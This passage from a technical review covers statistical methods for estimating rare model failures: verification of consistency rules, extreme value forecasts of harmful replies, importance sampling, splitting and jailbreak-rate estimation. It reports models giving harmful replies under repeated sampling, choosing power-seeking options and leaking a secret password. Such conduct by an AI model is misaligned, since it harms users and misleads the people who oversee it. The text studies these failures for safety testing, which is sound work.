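With full access to a model, a tester can sometimes prove that no contradiction exists. Minervini and colleagues managed this for some simple rules. One of their models scores a relation $r$ between two entities as $\sum_i \theta_{r,i}\,h_{1,i}\,h_{2,i}$, where every number in an embedding lies between 0 and 1. Take the rule that a country contains its capital. The model breaks it when "has as its capital" scores higher than "contains", and the largest possible excess is

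$$\sum_i \max(0,\; \theta_{\text{capital},i} - \theta_{\text{contains},i}),$$

because the worst embeddings have a 1 wherever the difference is positive and a 0 elsewhere. If the differences are 0.2, −0.4 and −0.1, the worst violation is 0.2. If training brings the 0.2 down to zero, no pair of entities can break the rule, including ones that nobody has added yet.

Deeper networks are much harder to check. A common type of neuron outputs $\max(0,x)$, so it is either off or passes its input on unchanged. Once a tester knows which neurons are on, the network is a linear formula and easy to check. But 300 neurons can have up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, or about $10^{90}$. Fluri and colleagues note that proving even a simple property, that no small change to an input alters the answer, is NP-hard. No known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case, and a fast method would also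 solve many other problems believed to be intractable.

Verifiers therefore calculate bounds on the outputs without following every pattern. Most work concerns local robustness, which means that the answer stays the same for all inputs close to a given one. Consistency rules compare several answers, so the verifier makes a copy of the network for each input and bounds the difference between their outputs. Suppose a network outputs $3\max(0, x-5)$ for $x$ between 0 and 10, and two inputs differ by at most 0.1. Each output can be anything from 0 to 15, so bounding them separately shows only that they differ by at most 15. Tracking the difference through the network shows that it can't exceed 0.3.

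These limits are safe but often too loose. If a network subtracts one neuron from an identical one, its output is always zero, but a method that limits the two neurons separately might allow a difference of 0.2 and raise a false alarm. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce such errors by splitting the problem. They pick a neuron, treat the cases where its input is larger in the first copy and in the second separately, and repeat until they have proved every case or found a real violation. On 817 problems, their method settled more problems, and faster, than the alternatives they tried, though it can still fail to reach an answer. The problems involved aircraft collision avoidance and recognizing digits, small images and traffic signs, all with plain feed-forward networks.

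Developers can also build a network that has to obey the rule, instead of checking a finished one. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) starts from rules of the same form, $P \implies Q$. It places a complicated network between two simple functions, a floor and a ceiling, and clips the network's internal values to stay between them, so the proof has to deal only with the simple functions. All of the trained models provably obeyed their rules on every possible input. One rule limited how much a prediction of reoffending could change when only the person's race changed.

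The guarantee reduced accuracy somewhat. In recognizing the digit zero, an unconstrained network was right 99.6% of the time. Networks with guaranteed limits on how much small pixel changes could affect the score averaged 98.8% for the smallest changes and 95.9% for the largest. Francobaldi and colleagues leave two extensions to future work, inputs of varying length and transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

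A tester can still prove that a language model is consistent on a small family of questions by asking all of them. A template with fifty countries and twenty years makes 1,000 questions, and asking each one and its negation takes 2,000 runs. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, finding no contradictions in those runs proves that it is consistent on that family. Adding five slots to the template, each of which can take any of 10,000 words, would multiply the number of questions by $10^{20}$.

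## The view that rare violations can be forecast from ordinary behaviour

A count of passes and failures doesn't show how narrowly a model passed. Suppose two models each pass 1,000 negation tests at a threshold of 0.2. The first model's ten highest violation scores lie between 0.15 and 0.19, and the second never scores above 0.02. Both get the same 0.3% upper bound on their failure rate, but the first looks much closer to failing. To quantify this difference, people who favour forecasting measure how quickly violations become rarer as they get larger, then extend the trend to violations too large to have appeared in the test.

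A few thousand tests may be enough to show the trend, whereas counting failures directly would take billions. Some forecasters also use activity inside the model that doesn't appear in its answer. But the tester has to assume that large contradictions have the same causes as small ones, or at least that their frequency follows the same trend.

### Extending the trend in chess

Fluri and colleagues' tests on rotated and reflected chess boards can illustrate the idea, although the calculation here is not theirs. The engine's evaluations differed by more than 0.25 on 0.6% of positions and by more than 0.5 on 0.09%, so raising the threshold by 0.25 multiplied the share by 0.15. If the tail is exponential, each further increase of 0.25 multiplies the share by 0.15 again, and the share above 0.75 should be $0.09\% \times 0.15 \approx 0.014\%$, or 27 of the 200,000 positions. The observed share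 was 0.02%, or about 40 positions.

A forecast from smaller differences does much worse. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.25, the share of differences above it fell from 6.1% to 0.6%. Extending that decline gives 0.013% above 0.5, a seventh of the true figure, and less than 0.0003% above 0.75, which is too low by a factor of about 75. Perhaps most small differences are ordinary imprecision, while a large one usually means that the engine missed something like a checkmate. To forecast well, the tester has to fit the trend to larger differences, and there are few of those.

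### The shape of the tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such tails. Its central theorem concerns the highest of many independent draws from one distribution. As the number of draws grows, the highest draw, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three types of distribution, if it settles at all. A matching result covers the scores above a high threshold $u$:

$$\Pr(\text{score} > u+t \mid \text{score} > u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi t}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

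Here $\sigma$ sets the scale of the tail and $\xi$ its shape. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-t/\sigma}$, and the highest draw follows a Gumbel distribution. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavier tail, with more very high scores, while a negative $\xi$ gives a tail that stops at a maximum.

The tail's shape, $\xi$, strongly affects forecasts far above the threshold. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the share of tail scores that exceed the threshold by more than 0.5 is 0.7% if $\xi$ is zero, 3.1% if it is 0.2, and zero if it is −0.2. With only ten scores above the threshold, the standard error of an estimate of $\xi$ is about 0.3, which is too large to distinguish these cases. Forecasters often assume one shape and check whether it predicts well.

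### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) made forecasts of this kind for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to know whether a model that refuses every dangerous request in a small test would also refuse every one after release, when it might receive many thousands of times as many.

A model can reply differently to the same query, so each query $x$ has an elicitation probability $p(x)$, the probability that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. A model can refuse a request every time a tester tries it and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of complying.

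Small probabilities of this sort are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them when it always output the most likely next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request from the same model, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

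Jones and colleagues first estimate $p$ for every query in the test. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, they can calculate its probability from the probabilities the model gives to each word. Otherwise they sample many replies and count. They then convert each probability to an elicitation score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which spreads out the values near zero and can be any real number. A probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, and a probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.37.

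Next they take the ten highest scores. If the test has $m$ queries, about $i/m$ of all queries should score at least as high as the $i$-th highest. The researchers fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares,

$$\log \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

because in a Gumbel tail the share falls exponentially as the score rises. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, they find the score that one query in $n$ should exceed. Setting the left-hand side to $\log(1/n)$ gives

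$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

For example, suppose the line gives an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ for the worst query in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for the worst in 1,000. Because the line is straight in $\psi$, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast for the worst query |
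|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | −1.19 | 6.5% |

The same line reaches a probability of one half at about 2.4 billion queries, which gives a failure rate of about one query in 2.4 billion, where a failure is a query that would produce the behaviour at least half the time. A tester can also combine the forecasts for all queries into the chance of at least one bad reply, which can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce one. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad reply, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

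### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 queries and used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

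The forecasts had an average log error of 1.7, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal fit, which assumes all the scores follow a bell curve. These errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 lowered the method's log error by 0.68 but hardly helped the log-normal fit.

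The forecasts most relevant to a failure rate are of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts for thresholds that fewer than one query in $m$ exceeded. Their average log error was between 0.76 and 0.84, or a factor of six or seven, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal fit. The gap was similar, 1.05 against 4.10, when they forecast how often a system prompt would lead a model to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions.

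These are useful results for such small tests, but the deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests and drew queries from the same distribution. The one-in-2.4-billion figure in the example above comes from extrapolating a test of 1,000 queries by a factor of more than two million, far more than the researchers checked.

Even a rough forecast can help a tester decide which search to continue. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one, with the aim of finding the single most effective query. The forecasts were right about the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the same choice. When the two options actually differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

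The method also applies to contradictions. If a model answers a question and its negation in separate chats, the tester can multiply the probabilities of two answers to get the probability of that pair. Suppose the model answers "90%" to the question with probability 0.3 and "90%" to the negation with probability 0.001. The probability of this contradictory pair is 0.0003, and adding up the probabilities of all such pairs gives the total probability of a contradiction. If a chess engine always gives the same answer to the same input, each answer has probability zero or one, so the tester has to use the violation scores instead.

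Contradiction tests would also need many different questions. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording poorly predicts what users will see. They therefore used extreme value theory to forecast the worst case on queries they hadn't tested.

### Forecasting what a software search will find next

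Programmers face a similar decision about when to stop searching when they run a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Frias and colleagues, 2025) examines when it is safe to stop a fuzzer that runs a program on pairs of inputs and tries to make the two runs as different as possible. The inputs in a pair differed only in a secret, such as a password, and the researchers counted how many more instructions one run took than the other. A large difference could let an attacker work out the secret by timing the program. Searching for large differences in this way is close to searching for high violation scores.

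For one password checker, the forecasts came from an exponential tail fitted to the first 3,226 samples. Thirteen of these had a difference above the threshold of 32 instructions, and the largest difference was 69. The forecast for the largest difference in the next 20,000 samples was 73.3, with an interval from 47.7 to 98.9, and the fuzzer found 96. For the next 1,000 samples, the forecast was 43.3, with an interval from 36.3 to 50.3, and the fuzzer found 84. All five forecasts for this program were too low, and only the one for 20,000 samples had an interval that included the value the fuzzer found.

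Baez and colleagues report no underestimates in their wider experiments, and overestimates of 33% to 207%. In the password example, however, they measured the error from the top of the interval instead of from the forecast. Their method did better than older statistical bounds in 14% of cases and tied with them in 64%.

The theory assumes independent draws from one distribution, but a fuzzer builds new inputs from those that have worked best so far. The trend can therefore change as the search improves. Even an accurate forecast would show only what the same search is likely to find next. That helps in deciding when to stop searching, but it doesn't give a failure rate under a reference distribution.

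### Recombining internal activity

Wu and Hilton developed a method called quadratic logit decomposition, which uses a small language model's internals to estimate how often it would output one particular token on random text of a certain kind. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and they were limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

Just before it outputs a token, the model has a list of 512 numbers, its final activations. It uses them to calculate a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and outputs the token with the highest. Wu and Hilton recorded these activations on $n$ random inputs and rescaled them so that the different components were uncorrelated, a step known as whitening. They then chose a direction in this space and split each activation into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$. By combining every $a$ with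 every $b$, they got $n^2$ artificial activations, and their estimate was the share that would produce the target token:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \in S\},$$

where $S$ is the set of activations for which that token has the highest logit. With 65,536 runs there are 4.3 billion combinations. A computer doesn't have to try each one, because after sorting the $a$ values it can quickly find which of them work with a given $b$.

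Suppose the token appears only when $a$ and $b$ are both unusually high, and each is high enough on one input in 10,000. The tester will see six or seven high values of each, probably never on the same input. But the recombined sample contains about 43 pairs in which both are high, which gives an estimate of one in 100 million. The method works best when both parts contribute about equally, so Wu and Hilton chose the direction of the shortest rescaled activation that would produce the token.

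The estimate is right only if $a$ and $b$ are independent, and whitening doesn't guarantee that. For example, let $x$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $y = x^2$. The two are uncorrelated, but $x$ determines $y$. In a language model, one odd kind of input might make both $a$ and $b$ high, and the true probability could then be as large as one in 10,000. If high values of $a$ and $b$ never occur together, the true probability is zero.

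Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the method usually overestimates, most of all for the rarest outputs. Their own method draws activations from a fitted distribution instead of recombining recorded ones, though it also treats the components as independent. It had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. They point out that an auditor worried about catastrophes may prefer the method that overestimates. They also criticise Wu and Hilton for adjusting the estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which a tester of a real model wouldn't have.

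Methods that search for actual inputs did better in Wu and Hilton's tests, but it can be possible to estimate the probability of a rare output even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. Their example is a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a scrambled 256-bit summary of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but someone who knows how the function works can still estimate the probability that a random input has that hash as about $2^{-256}$.

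### Estimating a failure rate from the weights

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit laboratory that has since made beating random sampling its main research goal. The center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a model that causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. If each condition has a probability of one in a million and the model's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing all three conditions together would take about $10^{18}$.

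The laboratory conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. According to its matching sampling principle, there is always an explanation of a network's structure, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate average outputs at least as well as sampling could in the same time. The explanation needn't make sense to a person. The algorithm has to reason from structure instead of assuming that the inputs it has tried are typical. If it runs a network on 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs, gets 1 each time, and has no structural reason to expect the same elsewhere, it should estimate the average as $100/2^n$. A tester using random samples would estimate it as 1.

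Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for simple networks with random weights. They calculate how values are distributed after each layer, without running the network on any particular input. For example, suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0,x)$ and its input $x$ follows a standard bell curve. Its output then has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. A neuron in the next layer that adds up 100 such independent outputs, each multiplied by 0.1, has a mean of 3.99 and the same variance. If its values also followed a bell curve, they would exceed 7 for about one in eight million inputs.

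The true frequency is about one in 570,000, because each output is skewed towards high values and some of that skew remains in the sum. Wu and colleagues therefore track cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution's mean, variance, skew and finer details, including how different neurons vary together.

In tests on networks with three ordinary layers and a final threshold, the method had a computing budget equivalent to about 5,695 random samples. With that budget, random sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about one in 5,700. The method's relative error was below 30% at probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it outperformed the alternatives until they were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

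Estimation is much harder for trained networks, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only the first few will miss them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests building up a record during training of which cumulants to track. By 2025, the center had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. None of this work yet gives a failure rate for a working language model, let alone a rate of contradictions between several of its answers.

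### Failures with a separate cause

A model might be nearly consistent on ordinary questions but very inconsistent on questions about 29 February. If one question in 100,000 mentions that date, a test of 1,000 questions has only a 1% chance of including one. The ten highest scores will almost certainly come from ordinary questions, so a line fitted to them won't predict the inconsistency on questions about 29 February. A million questions from users, however, will include about ten that mention the date. Recombining activations doesn't solve this, because the sample probably won't contain the unusual activity.

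In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse errors in the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues. They show that noise in the few highest scores usually raises the forecast at the standard settings, while a curved tail can raise or lower it. Omitting a rare kind of input from the test lowers the forecast. If common inputs carry little information about rare ones, fitting the line differently cannot help.

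They found the problem in real data when they used conversations that the WildChat collection marks as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only eight times larger. Jones and colleagues mostly overestimated, perhaps because all their queries for a given substance came from one set of instructions and were more alike than real users' messages.

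Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting the deployment from the test. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords it hadn't trained on. A gentler version of the training reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model.

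This training can backfire, because a model can also become more predictable by failing more often. In an early version without safeguards, the forecasts improved but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 0.11 to more than 0.5. The researchers therefore blocked the parts of each update that would have raised a risk score. Their method also needs a large sample of inputs to train on, and they tested it only on the kinds of input that the sample contained. It might fix a problem that appears only on leap days if the sample included leap days, but a developer with that sample would already have found the problem.

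Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast after release as real queries come in. If a new kind of failure first appeared in mild forms, this would catch it earlier than waiting for a complete failure. Estimates from the model's weights might do better, because the part of the network that mishandles leap days exists whether or not a test question activates it, but those methods don't yet work on trained language models.

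A tester can also look for separate causes directly. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer forecasting partly because deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test. That is a good reason for caution when testing an AI agent that can act in the world, but it hardly applies when testing for contradictions, since two incompatible answers about a leap day do no harm.

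## The view that a search can be reweighted into a failure rate

A search usually turns up more violations than random sampling because it favours inputs likely to cause them, so the share of its tests that fail isn't the failure rate. A tester can correct for this if the search draws its inputs at random from a known distribution. If the search draws one type of question 500 times as often as the reference distribution would, each violation on that type counts as 1/500 of a violation. Weighting every violation this way turns the search results into an estimate of the failure rate.

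People who hold this view see no need to choose between searching for failures and estimating their rate. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of finding bad inputs can also be used to estimate how common they are, as long as the tester can calculate how to reweight the results. The estimate is based on violations the tester has seen, unlike a forecast from milder scores.

### Reweighting the draws

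Let $P(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ under the reference distribution and $Q(x)$ its probability under the search. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the model's answers contain a violation and 0 if they don't. The failure rate is

$$p=\sum_x P(x)\,I(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,I(x).$$

The second sum is an average over draws from the search, so a tester who draws $n$ inputs from $Q$ can estimate it with

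$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,I(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

This is importance sampling, and $w$ is the importance weight.

Suppose one question in 1,000 involves a leap day, and a model contradicts itself on 1% of those questions and on no others. Its failure rate is one in 100,000, and 1,000 random tests would almost certainly turn up no contradictions. The tester instead draws 500 questions about leap days and 500 about everything else. Leap-day questions now make up half the tests instead of a thousandth, so each has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. The model will contradict itself on about five of them, and the estimated failure rate is $5 \times 0.002/1{,}000$, or one in 100,000. With only five contradictions, the estimate has a standard error of about 45%, but plain sampling would need 100,000 tests on average to find one.

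Suppose the model also contradicts itself on 10% of questions about time zones, which make up another thousandth of the distribution. The true failure rate is then 11 in 100,000. The 500 tests outside leap days have about a 39% chance of including a time-zone question, but only about a 5% chance of including a time-zone violation. The other 95% of runs give an estimate of around one in 100,000, an eleventh of the true rate. When a time-zone violation does appear, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 0.2%, which is 18 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is correct, but almost every run gives an estimate that is badly wrong. If the tester had drawn all 1,000 questions from leap days, even the average would be wrong, because no run could include a time-zone question.

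Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two things that make such an estimate unreliable. Let $r$ be the share of the search's draws that are violations. Let $P^*$ and $Q^*$ be the reference and search distributions restricted to violations. The squared relative error is, on average,

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],\qquad \chi^2=\sum_x\frac{\big(P^*(x)-Q^*(x)\big)^2}{Q^*(x)}.$$

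The first term is large when the search rarely finds a violation, and the second is large when it finds violations in the wrong proportions. If half the draws are violations and the proportions are right, 100 draws give a relative error of 10%, however rare the violations are in ordinary use. A search that drew only violations, in exactly the right proportions, would have no error, but building it requires already knowing $p$.

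Drawing violations in the wrong proportions greatly increases the number of tests needed, and the problem is hard to notice. Suppose two kinds of violation are equally common, but 99% of those the search draws are of one kind. Then $\chi^2$ is about 24, and getting the error down to 10% takes about 5,000 tests instead of 100. A tester who runs only 100 has a 61% chance of never seeing the other kind, in which case the estimate is about half the true rate. Testers often check the weights with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, taken over the violations found. It equals the number of violations when all the weights are the same, and falls towards one when a single weight dominates. If the tester in this example sees only one kind, the roughly 50 violations found all have equal weights, so the effective sample size is also about 50 and shows no problem. Yang and colleagues warn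 that no check on the observed weights can show that the search has covered violations it hasn't observed.

### Reaching severe violations through milder ones

Importance sampling requires some idea of where the violations are. Splitting, also called subset simulation, requires only a score that shows which inputs are closer to failing. With thresholds $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_L$ on the violation score $s$, the probability of passing the last one is

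$$\Pr(s>t_L)=\Pr(s>t_1)\,\Pr(s>t_2\mid s>t_1)\cdots\Pr(s>t_L\mid s>t_{L-1}).$$

If each of six factors is one in ten, the product is one in a million, and one in ten is easy to measure.

The tester might draw 1,000 inputs and set the first threshold so that the 100 highest scores pass it. The tester copies those 100 until there are 1,000 again, then makes a series of random changes to each copy. The tester undoes any change that brings the score below the threshold, and accepts any other change from $x$ to $x'$ with probability $\min(1, P(x')/P(x))$, assuming the reverse change is equally likely to be proposed. The new population then follows the reference distribution restricted to scores above the threshold, and its top 100 set the next threshold. Without the acceptance rule, this would be close to the genetic search that Fluri and colleagues ran on chess positions, which finds violations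 but doesn't measure how common they are.

In plain sampling, the relative error is one over the square root of the number of violations found, so an error of 10% requires about 100 violations, or $100/p$ tests. In splitting, a factor of one in ten estimated from $N$ independent inputs has a squared relative error of $9/N$, and over $L$ levels these errors add up to roughly $9L/N$. A 10% error overall means a squared error of 0.01, which requires $900L$ inputs per level and $900L^2$ in total.

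| Failure rate | Plain sampling | Splitting, ideal case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 8,100 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 32,400 |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 72,900 |

In practice, the method takes more tests than this, because copies of one input stay similar for a while and so aren't independent, and because each round of changes requires many extra tests. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) allows 20,000 samples per level in its example, or about 100,000 in total for a rate of one in 100,000, compared with ten million for plain sampling.

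Consistency rules suit splitting because they have violation scores. On the recommended-move check, 19.5% of Leela's positions differed by more than 0.05. Of those, 13% differed by more than 0.1, 8% of that smaller group differed by more than 0.25, and 15% of the remainder differed by more than 0.5. Multiplying the four percentages gives 0.03%, the rate of differences above 0.5 that Fluri and colleagues measured directly. On mirrored positions, direct measurement found no differences above 0.75 in 400,000 tests, but splitting could continue from the about 40 positions that differed by more than 0.25.

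The method can still fail if severe violations don't have milder ones nearby. If a model is wildly inconsistent about leap days but almost perfectly consistent on every similar question, the early levels will fill up with unrelated questions, and the copies may never reach a leap day. Randomness in the model's answers also causes errors, because some questions pass a threshold only through an unlucky pair of answers. The tester has to either keep those answers as part of the sample or average enough repeats to remove the noise.

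### Learning from weaker versions

A good system fails too rarely for a tester to learn where to look, but an earlier version of it may fail often. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, used this idea to test a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. After training on 300,000 episodes, a typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000. Learning to predict falls from the trained humanoid alone would have taken far more episodes than training it did. But it had fallen much more often early in training, so the researchers trained a network on the existing training records to predict the probability of failure, $f(x)$, from the starting conditions $x$ and the stage of training.

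To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions, picked the one with the highest predicted risk and ran the agent from there. This took a median of five episodes for the car and 33 for the humanoid, compared with 1,000 and 110,000 for random testing. The median reduction was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. They also tried a simpler method, restarting from every situation that had caused a failure in training. It took a median of 10,000 episodes on the humanoid, but for one agent it found nothing, because the agent had learned to handle those situations.

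To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting conditions from the reference distribution and kept each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. The square root appears because the same start doesn't always lead to failure. If one start fails 1% of the time and another 0.01%, the first should be ten times as likely to be kept, rather than a hundred times. Getting 95% of estimates within a factor of three of the true rate took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, reductions of 14-fold and 34-fold. The researchers had measured the true rates separately with five million and 20 million plain episodes.

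The humanoid's saving fell from 3,100-fold for finding one failure to 34-fold for estimating the failure rate, because an estimate has to cover all the weak spots in roughly the right proportions, while a search has to find only one. If the predictor's risk estimates are ten times too high everywhere, the correction cancels the error, but the method still relies on the weaker versions failing in the same sorts of places as the finished one. As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the computation.

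In chess, a tester can weaken Leela by having it search fewer nodes, which makes it contradict itself far more often. The tester could train a predictor on violations from single-node searches, which take little compute, and use it to choose positions for a longer search. For a language model, the weaker version could be an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. An older product might be less useful, because a predictor trained on GPT-3.5-turbo's trouble with the word "not" might direct the search to questions that a current model handles well.

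Uesato and colleagues didn't compare their method with splitting, which reaches severe failures by way of milder ones, because their agents either failed or didn't. Most consistency rules can be broken to different degrees, though a rule about yes-or-no answers may not be.

### Comparing estimates with known rates

Comparing the methods requires rare events with known rates. Wu and Hilton measured such rates by counting how often small transformers of one, two and four layers output a particular token. They used eight types of input, such as hexadecimal digits, Python code and jumbled English or Spanish words, and ran 4.3 billion samples for each type and model. They then gave each method only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the events even once.

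They tried two forms of importance sampling. In the simpler one, the search chooses each token independently, with probability

$$q_i(x_i)\propto p_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T},$$

where $p_i$ is the token's usual probability at position $i$. The score $s_i$ is a gradient estimate of how much the token raises the target's logit, and the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the search favours high scores. With $T=1$, a token that raises the logit by two becomes about seven times as likely relative to one with no effect. The other form scores whole inputs, so it can favour combinations of tokens. It moves through the possible inputs by swapping one token at a time, using gradients to suggest the swaps and an acceptance rule like the one in splitting.

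Both forms did better than quadratic logit decomposition, the method that recombines internal activity. Fitting a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one did worst, barely improving on a constant guess. The form with independent tokens did better on the smaller models, and the form with combinations did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think larger models respond more to interactions between tokens. The ranking also varied with the type of input. All the inputs had independently drawn tokens, which makes the weights easy to calculate but means that none of the tests used ordinary prose.

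### Scoring an estimator

The ranking depends on how the researchers penalize errors. If the true rate is $p$ and the estimate is $\hat p$, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

The penalty depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so a tenfold underestimate gets the same penalty whether the true probability is one in a billion or one in 100,000. The penalty is much larger for underestimates than for overestimates, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero. A search that finds nothing often gives an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them.

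Parulekar and Liu replace this with a family of penalties,

$$\int_p^{\hat p}(t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt,$$

where a tiny $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty for a zero finite. The number $\alpha$ sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. The table gives the penalties with $\varepsilon$ at zero, rescaled so that they don't depend on $p$.

| $\alpha$ | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
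|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Wu and Hilton's penalty) | 1.4 | 6.7 |

Parulekar and Liu used these penalties to test a form of splitting that works on a model's final activations instead of its text. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, and each level brings the activations closer to producing the target token. With $\alpha=1.5$, this method beat all the others, including both forms of importance sampling, on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With $\alpha=2$ and the same estimates, quadratic logit decomposition beat splitting, because it tends to overestimate and that setting penalizes overestimates lightly. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so the adjustment probably contributed to its first place in the earlier comparison.

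Someone deciding whether to release a model might reasonably choose $\alpha=2$, because missing a fault is worse than a false alarm, while someone choosing which of fifty faults to repair first might prefer 1.5. Squared error is a poor choice for either purpose. Yang and colleagues point out that an estimate ten times too high has a squared relative error of 81, while an estimate of zero has an error of only 1. They instead repeat each estimate many times and report the error, in powers of ten, that 95% of the repeats stay within, counting an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

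To apply splitting on activations to a negation rule, a tester would record the activations for a question and its negation together and raise their violation score. The method's weak point would be its assumption that the components are independent, because a consistency rule depends on how two sets of activations vary together.

### Splitting without a ready-made score

Wang and colleagues address failures that have no natural score, such as jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules. They use a neural network to turn each input into a list of numbers, then measure how close that list is to those of known failures. Splitting then uses this distance instead of the violation score. When they estimated how often small changes made a classifier misread handwritten digits, the average error of their estimates was 400 to 500 times lower than with a conventional score tuned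 by trial and error.

They also tried it on jailbreaks, using the internal activity of Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that checks conversations for safety. They imagined a population of users in which a fraction $\eta$ are attackers, and estimated the chance of a violation per turn of conversation. For values of $\eta$ of at least one in 1,000, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates are also estimates, uncertain by about 28% either way, so the two sets of estimates agree well, but their agreement can't show that either is accurate to a few per cent.

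Being close to known failures isn't the same as failing, so the researchers correct for the difference. If $A$ is the event that an input comes within some distance of the known failures and $T$ is a true failure, then

$$P(T)=P(A)\,\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(A\mid T)}.$$

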